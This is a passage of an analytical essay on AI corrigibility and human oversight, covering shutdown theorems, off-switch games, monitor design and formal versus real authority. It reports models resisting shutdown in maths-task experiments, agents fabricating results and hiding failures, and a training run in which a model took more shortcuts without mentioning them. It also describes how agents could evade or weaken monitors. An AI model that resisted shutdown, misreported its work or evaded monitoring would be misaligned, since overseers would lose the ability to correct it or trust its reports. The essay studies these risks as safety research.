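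Thorstad objects that this neutrality can leave an agent with much less than it could have had. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent averages about 50 when it could have had 100. Whether neutrality is worth that loss depends on how strongly an ordinary agent would resist shutdown. Thornley had proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the results of staying on will reliably prevent the button press. One condition is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only because of its consequences. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence of danger, and that an agent with some respect for people's wishes would mind defying it. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the agent already cares what people want, and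 a developer who relies on this needs evidence for it.

According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to account for much of the resistance. The models had little to lose in any of these tasks, so the results don't establish that any model meets the conditions of a shutdown theorem.

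*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. Developers put the AI in an inner sandbox and the shutdown button outside it. An AI capable enough to break out would press the button, which would warn everyone. An informal theorem in the paper concludes that developers would never create a dangerously capable AI if four assumptions hold: the sandbox accounts for every dangerous capability, developers test an AI of intermediate ability before building a stronger one, that intermediate AI breaks out and presses the button at once, and developers then stop building stronger AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, points out that engineers cannot guarantee the last assumption.

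### Errors in the AI's model of its goal

Uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities that the AI considers. Soares and colleagues gave an early warning about this, using the example of an AI meant to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

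*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a similar failure. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct and tells the AI what to do. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI counts the −50 as +54. It takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The error coincides with the bad outcome 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 50 × 5% = 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can expect to lose overall. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

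If engineers hard-code the AI to obey the button, the human's expected result rises to 0.9. The human asks for the safe action and shuts the AI down if it does something else. But the faulty version of the AI takes any route it can find on which the human never gets a chance to press the button. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which works if avoiding the button leaves the AI slightly worse off but fails if it leaves the AI slightly better off, for instance because the AI can use the button's hardware for something else.

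The off-switch theorem thus needs an error-free account of everything the human might value, and nobody knows how to write one for a general-purpose system. Carey would rather corrigibility depended on one small module that engineers can verify. *The Law of Stop* draws a broader conclusion, that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent and that regulators should therefore require permissions and external layers that work without its cooperation. The theorems don't fully support that conclusion, since each rules out only a particular construction. The policy is sensible for now, though, because an external limit can still work when the AI's goal is wrong.

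### Private information

Even an AI that has exactly the right goal may have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show this with an AI that helps someone delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running. The AI knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. Neither can tell the other, all four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

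| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The person refuses on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. Always waiting therefore yields 1 on average.

The AI and the person do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields 1 on average. When the AI waits, the person can infer that the code is modern and approve it only on version 2.0, so modern code yields 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75.

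Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the person already has all the relevant information that the AI observes, and that never deferring is optimal if the reverse is true. Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always waits for the person's decision if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the AI's best strategy is to run one type of code at once and wait only with the other. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, and the person decides less often. Letting the AI send a single extra message can also make it defer less, but if it can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal.

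These results assume one decision, a rational person, shared goals and a review that takes no time or effort. Current AI systems clearly have the private information, since a coding agent may have read hundreds of files that its reviewer hasn't opened. Nobody has established that they share people's goals. In the file example, the person benefits when the AI acts alone. But a developer who rewards results would be training the AI to bypass people, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish this from an AI bypassing them for its own ends.

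### The Oversight Game

The models so far mostly cover one or two decisions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) covers a long series of them. At each step, a trained AI with fixed behaviour proposes an action. A control layer around it, which is the AI player in the game, chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the control layer asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

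In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can't stop an AI that "plays", meaning it acts without waiting for approval. The paper leaves out overrides on purpose, to model situations in which forced intervention is impossible or too costly. The AI waits only if it chooses to, whereas an approval gate would force it to wait.

Their main theorem applies to potential games. In a potential game, a single function Φ tracks every player's incentives. If one player alone changes strategy, that player's expected total reward, V, changes by exactly as much as Φ does. It follows that

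V(AI) = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's strategy

V(human) = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's strategy

The theorem also depends on what Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, which says that the second term in the human's value does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. Roughly, the human gets no separate benefit from having the AI ask.

Suppose the AI stops asking in one situation and its value rises by 3. The human's strategy hasn't changed, so neither has the AI's second term, and Φ must have risen by 3. The human's value changes by the same 3 plus any change in the human's second term, and that change can't be negative. The human therefore gains at least 3, so under these conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human.

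The theorem follows almost entirely from its two conditions. An AI that gained by copying itself to an outside server at the human's expense would violate one of them. The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the human and the AI the same reward. The theorem is then immediate, because whatever raises one value raises the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts points for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. They prove that if any completely safe pair of strategies exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety. Someone still has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation.

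They also allow for small differences between the players. If each player's private reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains from playing. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. In one of their experiments the penalty for an unsafe step is 50, so a slight difference in rewards would allow a loss almost as large as that penalty.

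That experiment takes place on a grid where lava appears after the AI has finished its training. The human can recognise danger but not the best route, and picks a random safe move. Unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero as the AI learned when to ask and the human learned when to oversee. A second experiment used 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with language models playing both the AI and the human. On average, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. But the design guaranteed a safe result whenever the AI asked and the model playing the human oversaw, so the experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the overseer never makes a mistake.

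Engineers can write a shared reward for a training run, but they can't yet confirm that a capable model has adopted it as its goal. Nobody therefore knows whether current systems and their overseers are playing a potential game.

### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) shows that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for corrigibility across a class of environments in which the agent can shut down, tamper with its own reward, or cause catastrophes that its reward fails to penalise. Nayebi replaces the single reward with five scores in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can't make up for failure on a higher-priority score.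 This approach doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that this agent always waits for permission, even if the human is unreliable. This follows almost directly from the top score, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching itself off. The agent would ask about everything, and in the self-driving car it would wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi also shows that a perfectly corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, depending on the human. To rule this out, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever the evidence makes its action look worse than stopping.

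Nayebi then extends the guarantee to many steps, to agents that create other agents, and to scores that the AI has learned with some error, but only under very demanding conditions. The safety margins built into the weights must all exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task value. Because the smallest margin is less than the fourth weight and W is more than four times that weight, this condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1.3% of an immediate one. Over five steps, the bound on the probability of a violation then multiplies the learning error by more than 7,000. The condition for guaranteeing a net benefit is even stricter, because every safe step must be worth the maximum that any step can be worth and there can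 be no error.

No current system is known to satisfy these conditions. Nayebi suggests ways to estimate the five scores in today's language models, such as checking factual accuracy, but acknowledges that the measures of honesty and side effects are suited to chat-length interactions and would need richer data for agents that run for hours.

Nayebi proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, so an auditor could in principle clear an agent's first thousand actions, but this would not guarantee that the next action is corrigible.

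## Whether oversight removes the alignment problem or moves it

Nobody can yet prove that a capable AI system will always defer to people, but a company can still rely on a person to oversee the system and catch what goes wrong. A common objection is that this only moves the alignment problem. The company no longer has to trust the AI that does the work, but it has to trust whatever informs the person about that work, which may get less attention.

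### The displacement argument

Step by step, the objection is:

1. A human decision layer can act only on what reaches it.
2. When an AI system is much faster or more capable than its overseers, they can't examine everything it does, so an AI selects or summarises what they see.
3. If that AI is misaligned, it can steer the decision toward an outcome the overseers would reject.
4. The overseers can't reliably notice the steering, because that would take the full examination they were unable to do.
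5. The safety of the whole therefore still depends on the alignment of at least one AI component.

Suppose a research agent proposes training its own successor on two million new examples. The head of research has to approve the run, but she can't read all the examples, so she reads a four-page summary and some test results, both of which AI systems prepared. If the summary omits a group of examples that reward concealment, her approval gives the company no information about them, even though she had full authority and used it conscientiously.

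People can act only on the information that reaches them, but an AI may not have to select all of it. The head of research could draw 300 examples at random and read them herself. If 1% of the two million examples reward concealment, she has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If only 100 of them do, her chance is about 1.5%, and she would still have to recognise the problem when she read the example. So people can find widespread faults without trusting an AI to point them out, but they are unlikely to find rare ones this way.

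Safety may have to rest on some AI component, but oversight could still reduce risk, because that component could be much easier to align than the agent it checks. Similarly, a bank depends on the honesty of its auditors but is still safer with them than without them.

### Where the problem can go

A misaligned agent can undermine oversight most directly through its own reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, points to research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, replacing sources they couldn't reach, or fabricating files. In tests by Anthropic, some models secretly changed the work they had been given instead of refusing it or raising a concern. Auditors can expose false claims about what an agent did by comparing its summary with the raw log of its actions, but the log is less helpful for working out why the agent did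 it.

Reading the logs is too much work for people, so companies use AI monitors to do it. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. AI then filters and summarises these further, and people read about 50 of them. Nearly all other activity is accepted because the monitors did not flag it. If the agent and the monitor are versions of the same model, they may well share the same flaws. An agent that helps to build or test monitors could also weaken them. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents also sabotage the evaluation of their successors.

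The alignment problem can also affect the overseer's judgement. An accurate report can still influence a reader through its emphasis or the order of the options. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite findings that people prefer and trust models that agree with them, and that some users gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their beliefs or values had drifted away from reality. An AI that learns to win approval could therefore do so by changing the overseer's beliefs or values. Even if the AI doesn't change the overseer's values, the outcome depends on whether those values are good.

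Finally, the overseer works for an institution, which sets the workload and decides what happens to people who refuse approval too often. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work forces reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to hand the review to more AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people not oversee work if they benefit from its approval. These institutional pressures would remain even if every AI component were perfectly aligned. The displacement argument's conclusion is therefore too narrow, because safety can come to depend on a firm's incentives as well as its software.

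### When approval becomes a training signal

An overseer's decisions can shape the next version of the AI. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond to them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a feedback loop that can start when an overseer gets tired and approves a plan because it reads well, when an alert overseer might have questioned it and withheld approval. If the developer counts that approval as success, training favours whatever tired people approve of, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs discourage careful review, which makes later approvals even less reliable.

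Training on approvals can favour reports that omit problems even if the overseer is tired in fewer than half of reviews. In a hypothetical example, an agent can write either a careful report that lists open problems or a confident one that leaves them out. When alert, the overseer approves 80% of careful reports and 50% of confident ones. When tired, the overseer approves 60% of careful reports and 95% of confident ones. Training then favours the confident report if the overseer is tired in more than about 46% of reviews.

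This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval stops being a reliable sign that an action is correct and well scrutinised. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi piece the loop together from separate findings about fatigue, flattery and training, and don't measure it in a deployed product. They propose checking approvals against independent measures of review quality. That seems sensible even if the loop turns out to be weak, because a company can't find out how strong it is without checking.

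An AI monitor can distort training in a similar way. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule pays when

extra reward from breaking the rule > probability of detection × penalty

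Suppose an agent gains an extra reward of 10 for each violation and a penalty of 50 for each one the monitor catches. Violations then increase its expected reward if the monitor catches fewer than one in five. If the monitor catches 30% at first, each violation lowers the agent's reward by 5 on average. Further training makes the agent better at its task and also better at evading the monitor. If the detection rate falls to 10%, each violation raises the reward by 5 on average, and the extra training has made the agent less safe. Baum expects a better monitor to help but sees the result as a high-stakes game of cat and mouse. Separate alignment training may not be enough either, because an agent that can tell when it is in such training can learn to respect the rules only then.

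This analysis establishes an incentive, and there is some evidence that models respond to incentives of this kind. *Why do models task game* (2026) found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

Google came across a clearer case by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts ended up acting on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During a small training run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared. But features of the model's solutions associated with such shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took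 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's written reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

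Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls training on the signal that developers use to detect misbehaviour *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Such training teaches the model to defeat the signal where people need it most. It is hard to avoid with a human decision layer, because reviewers' refusals are natural training data and learning from them could make the agent better behaved. But an agent that learns from every refusal also learns what its reviewers fail to notice. A reasonable compromise is to train on some reviews and keep others, done by different reviewers with different methods, entirely out of training.

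### The dispute over tool AI

A more ambitious answer is tool AI, which is meant to have no stake in the decision and so no outcome to steer toward. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an all-powerful agent and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. With a tool, people can get that feedback by examining and testing each recommendation before acting on it. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he didn't expect it to trick anyone on purpose.

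Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the display step is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer's recommendation to move a pawn is based on a search tree with billions of possible sequences of moves. To explain the recommendation, the software has to choose a tiny part of that tree, and it needs a criterion for choosing. If the criterion is whether an explanation leads to good outcomes, the software may give false explanations that get people to act in ways that produce the outcomes it rates as good. If the criterion is predictive accuracy, it can give a gloomy forecast that comes true because people believe it. Some answers also can't be checked. For example, a tool might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

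Yudkowsky wanted someone to work out exactly what is gained when a plan passes through a human, and admitted that he had made little progress on this himself. He didn't argue that any particular failure was certain.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick with tool AIs even if they are safer. The argument is partly economic. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Pistillo and colleagues quote a more extreme figure from Anthropic, whose Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make the sessions five times as fast. Some of the waiting is presumably due to people being away from their desks, but a competitor that doesn't wait for them still saves that time.

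The other part concerns intelligence. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run, and these choices make it better at answering questions as well as at acting. An agent that only gives answers does everything a tool does, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. Gwern illustrates where this leads with advanced chess, in which people play with computer assistance. At first, the players chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

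Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on oracle AI, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the tool itself may be the most useful resource available, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Karnofsky had anticipated the objection about competition. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals either. The remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

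Events have partly supported each of them. Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can be separated, because engineers can give the same language model powerful tools or none. Gwern was right that demand would lead to agents, which AI companies now build and sell. Removing the power to act still helps when someone can enforce it, because a tool that misleads its user can't act on the deception unless the user does. However, Yudkowsky's point about explanations still holds, and it is another version of the displacement argument, since the alignment problem moves from what the AI does to what it tells people.

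### Easier checks, simpler checkers and more time

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Yudkowsky mentions that researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a proposed solution in a minute by turning the cube, whether or not the AI that proposed it is honest. But some things are harder to check. Confirming that no shorter solution exists may take a great deal of computing. Similarly, people can confirm that the successor passed a particular test much more easily than they can confirm that it has no hidden aims. Experiments on weak overseers test how far checking remains easier than finding for questions like the one about hidden aims.

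Christiano makes a related argument about deception in a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*. He argues that judging from a description whether an AI's proposed action would mislead someone should be easier than inventing the deception. This is plausible if the description is complete, but if the same AI wrote it, it may leave out the misleading part.

The checker can also be much simpler than the agent. A monitor that only detects attempts to copy model weights to an outside server needs no long-term memory, tools or plans of its own. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes "watchdogs", small, fast systems outside the agent that react to unusual behaviour or to particular bad outcomes. They work best if the agent doesn't know how they are set up. Scientist AI as a guardrail applies the idea of a checker without goals to a much more capable system. Engineers can test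 a narrow monitor more thoroughly than a general agent, and the monitor has less opportunity to scheme. But it may miss subtle dangers. For example, a watchdog that detects forbidden file transfers would not flag a training set that slowly makes a model less honest.

Delay helps even when nobody can judge the proposal at the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that a test, a user or a rival team exposes a flaw in the successor. Waiting seven days before deployment then gives about a 52% chance of finding the flaw while it is still easy to fix. If engineers can also restore the old model afterwards, a mistaken approval does less harm. Neither measure requires the head of research to outthink the agent. Both are much weaker against a flaw that stays hidden until after deployment, or against an AI that has reason to wait.

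### Approximate corrigibility

These replies accept that some component has to be aligned and look for one that is easy to align. Christiano's essay argues that an AI doesn't need a precise theory of human values if it cares about its overseer's present wishes, including the wish to be able to correct it. It only needs to know, for example, that people dislike lies and want a machine to turn off when they press the off button. Christiano contrasts this with an AI that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals, and that would become the overseer's adversary if its goals differed even slightly.

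Christiano also expects corrigibility to be self-correcting. An AI that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would want its successor to know them better, so it tries to build one that does. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble doesn't matter, rather than along a balance beam.

A simple formula, which is not Christiano's, shows what the disagreement is about. Let eₙ be the error in generation n, r the fraction of it that survives into the next generation, and d the new error that each generation adds:

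eₙ₊₁ = r × eₙ + d

With r = 0.5 and d = 1, the error settles at 2 whatever its starting size. With r = 1.1 and the same d, it keeps growing, and exceeds 57 after 20 generations even if it starts at zero. Christiano in effect argues that r stays below 1 as long as the error is too small to disrupt corrigibility. If the error is larger, the AI no longer wants correction, and the formula with the low r no longer applies.

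Christiano acknowledges that this argument mostly covers situations like those in training, and that a disposition an AI learned there can fail elsewhere. He suggests addressing this with adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make the system fail. Christiano also reports Yudkowsky's worry that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people and then behave in unforeseen ways once it is more intelligent. Developers can't directly measure the motive behind an action, so they may reward an AI that merely appears to want correction. Even an AI that is willing to accept correction benefits little from that willingness if neither it nor its overseer knows that something is wrong.

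Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that every small error leads to disaster, but a company can't use it to determine whether the AI it has built is close enough to the target for the repairs to begin.

### The regress of overseers

If an AI monitor watches the research agent, something presumably has to watch the monitor, and something else has to watch that. Pistillo and colleagues describe reviewers who hand their work to more AI agents, which already adds a few layers to be watched. Nobody could build an endless series of overseers, so this regress looks like a decisive objection to using AI for oversight.

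But the series can stop at something that needs no alignment, such as a spending limit in the bank's software or a server with no connection to the internet. It can also stop at a question small enough for a person to answer directly. Some safeguards on the overseer don't need another overseer at each decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend scheduling breaks, rotating between tasks and planting known errors in the agent's work, and they point out that these measures keep working when the overseer's judgement is failing.

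Christiano's inductive answer is iterated amplification, in which each model helps a person train the next, so the chain of oversight leads back to a person instead of forward to ever more powerful monitors. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving corrigibility and nothing repairs the failures, the chance that corrigibility survives 69 steps is about 50%. Christiano's case therefore depends heavily on corrigibility being self-repairing.

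Adding monitors in parallel avoids the long chain but runs into a different limit. Suppose all the monitors miss a share s of dangerous actions for the same reason, and each independently misses a share m of the rest. With n monitors, the share that gets past all of them is

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

Suppose all monitors miss the same 5% of dangerous actions (s), and each independently misses 20% of the rest (m). One monitor then misses 24% of dangerous actions, two miss 8.8% and three miss 5.8%. Adding more monitors can't bring the figure below 5%, and the benefit of each extra one quickly becomes negligible. A company therefore needs monitors with different weaknesses, not an infinite series of them. If they all come from one misaligned model, s could be close to 100% for the actions that matter most.

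### When moving the problem is a gain

Moving the alignment problem from one part of a system to another helps when people have better reason to trust the second part than the first, and when a failure in one doesn't tend to cause a failure in the other. The added safety must also outweigh the risk from any extra freedom the company gives the agent because of it.

For a single AI monitor, this can be written down. Suppose the research agent is misaligned. Let q be the probability that the monitor is misaligned too and lets everything through, and m the share of dangerous actions that a sound monitor misses. Let k be the factor by which the company increases the agent's activity because a monitor is present. Compared with having no monitor, expected harm is multiplied by

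k × [q + (1 − q) × m]

The monitor helps if the result is below 1. Suppose a company uses a copy of the agent as the monitor. The copy is good at spotting dangerous actions, so m is only 10%, but it probably shares the agent's faults, so q is 80%. If the company then lets the agent do 50% more, the result is 1.5 × 0.82 = 1.23, so the monitor has increased the harm. A simpler monitor with separate training might miss 30% of dangerous actions but have a q of only 5%. With the same increase in activity, the result is about 0.5, so this monitor roughly halves the harm.

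Engineers can estimate m by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor misses, but this method doesn't work for q, because a misaligned monitor that recognises the test could pass it. Evidence for a low q has to come mainly from how people built the monitor, what data they used and whether the agent had any part in the work. A research agent that designs its own successor should therefore not also design the monitor that will watch that successor.

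## Why formal authority may not give real control

Suppose the company follows that advice, and both the research agent and its monitor are honest. The head of research still decides whether to train the successor, and nobody is trying to get around her. Even so, she can end up with little influence over the result, either because she doesn't know enough to disagree with the agent or because her company can no longer wait for her.

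### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, for example, but the directors often follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

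In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent choose among projects that all look alike until someone investigates them. With probability E, the principal finds out what the projects are worth and picks the best one for her, which is worth B. Otherwise she relies on the agent, who knows the answer with probability e and recommends the project the agent likes best. On average that project is worth a fraction a of B to her, so a measures how far their interests coincide. Leaving out the cost of her investigation, her expected payoff is

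E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B

Let B be 100 and e be 0.99, so that the AI agent nearly always knows the answer. An overseer who is informed 80% of the time gets about 98 if alignment, a, is 0.9 and about 84 if it is 0.2. An overseer who is informed only 5% of the time gets about 90 and 24. The drop in alignment lowers the first overseer's result by 14 points and the second's by 66, although both have the same right to overrule the agent. The result depends more on alignment when the overseer knows less, as expected from the displacement argument.

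If a really is 0.9, the poorly informed overseer loses only 8 points by knowing so little, so it may be rational for her not to look. In the model, the gain from becoming informed is (1 − a × e) × B, which is 55 points with an agent that knows the answer half the time and 11 with one that knows it 99% of the time. But if a is only 0.2, the gain with the second agent is 80 points, and an overseer who has stopped looking is unlikely to discover that a is so low.

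Workload and urgency have a similar effect. A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each of them, and one who has to decide before a product becomes obsolete makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole think a firm benefits from some overload, because subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. AI agents presumably don't need that encouragement, so overload would weaken an AI company's oversight without bringing this benefit.

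The model also assumes that the agent's choice is never worse for the principal than doing nothing, which is why she approves it even when she knows nothing about it. That assumption is dangerous for advanced AI. If 90% of an agent's proposals are worth 100 and the other 10% lose 1,000, approving everything loses 10 per proposal on average. An overseer who can't tell the good proposals from the bad should refuse them all. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that she can do better by withholding approval until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful projects. Formal authority therefore gives even an ignorant overseer some leverage if she is willing to refuse.

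A human overseer has less leverage if the AI decides what she can choose from. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI advice in companies. It warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still formally approve the decisions.

### Why overseers stop looking

Most overseers are employees and need a reason to investigate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that can let either a person or an AI decide. The AI's choices fit the organisation's interests better, but a person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to learn about the options. If the organisation wants that person to stay informed, it is more likely to leave the decision to them and may even invest less in making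 the AI reliable.

Paying people for good results doesn't easily solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Suppose, as a simplified example, that checking a case takes a dollar's worth of a reviewer's effort and always reveals any error. If the AI is right 90% of the time, checking changes the result in one case in ten, so the bonus for a correct result has to be at least $10. That minimum rises to $100 at 99% accuracy and $1,000 at 99.9%. The employer would also have to pay the bonus on nearly every case, since nearly every result is correct. Paying reviewers for finding planted errors avoids this problem, because the employer chooses how many to plant.

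Overseers may also overestimate how much they know (E in the model). According to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

More accurate AI may need just as much checking, or more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If the agency used to approve 20 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now approves 30 out of 3,000, so harmful approvals rise by half even though each decision is more reliable. Errors also make up a smaller share of decisions, and human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors.

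### Requisite variety

Even a well-informed overseer can have too few ways to respond. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby proved a limit of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's records can go wrong in three ways, and its overseer has three possible responses:

| What the agent is doing | Cut network access | Freeze spending | Restore a backup |
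|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out private data | No harm | Data leaks | Data leaks |
| Overspending | Money lost | No harm | Money lost |
| Corrupting records | Records lost | Records lost | No harm |

An overseer who recognises the fault in time can always prevent harm. If there is no backup, however, the company loses its records whenever the third fault occurs, no matter how alert she is. Ashby's law of requisite variety covers cases like this one, where no single response has the same outcome for two different faults. In such cases

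number of different outcomes ≥ number of faults / number of responses

If an overseer has only three responses to nine possible faults, at least three different outcomes remain possible, and at most one of them is the outcome the overseer wants. Ashby concluded from his law of requisite variety that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although he left the claim to be tested later. A general-purpose agent can go wrong in too many ways for one person to have a separate remedy for each.

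But an overseer can often use one response for many faults. When she refuses a proposal, usually nothing happens, whatever was wrong with it, so a veto can deal with thousands of different faults. Ashby showed that if one response can have the same outcome for up to k faults, the lower limit on the number of different outcomes is k times smaller. With nine faults and a k of 9, the limit no longer constrains the overseer. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids many kinds of poison.

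An overseer who can veto an AI's proposals must still recognise which ones to refuse, and a veto works only while doing nothing is safe. For example, stopping an agent halfway through repairs to a power grid could be worse than letting it finish.

Handling recurring faults also takes less capacity than it appears to. In one of Ashby's examples, a heated water bath faces three kinds of disturbance. A run of 400 disturbances has 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a machine with three rules can handle them all. Similarly, if someone has foreseen a fault, engineers can write a rule for it once, such as a spending limit, and let software apply it a million times.

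People can also set goals and leave the actions to an AI. Ashby showed that if a perfect regulator obeys a controller, the controller can completely control the outcome just by choosing the target. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Someone who chooses among ten targets needs only ten options, even if reaching the target takes a million actions. However, a regulator that perfectly pursues whatever target people give it is already an aligned AI, so high-level control solves the capacity problem only if someone has already solved the alignment problem.

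### The growing cost of a human step

Vetoes and goals take time to consider, and that time becomes more expensive as AI gets faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it accelerates. If a human step takes a share h of the original time and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If the human step takes 10% of the time, the process can never become more than ten times as fast, even if everything else is instantaneous. Consider a project that originally takes 100 hours, including ten hours of human review:

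| Speed of the other work | Total time | Share spent on review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 100 hours | 10% | 1.1 times |
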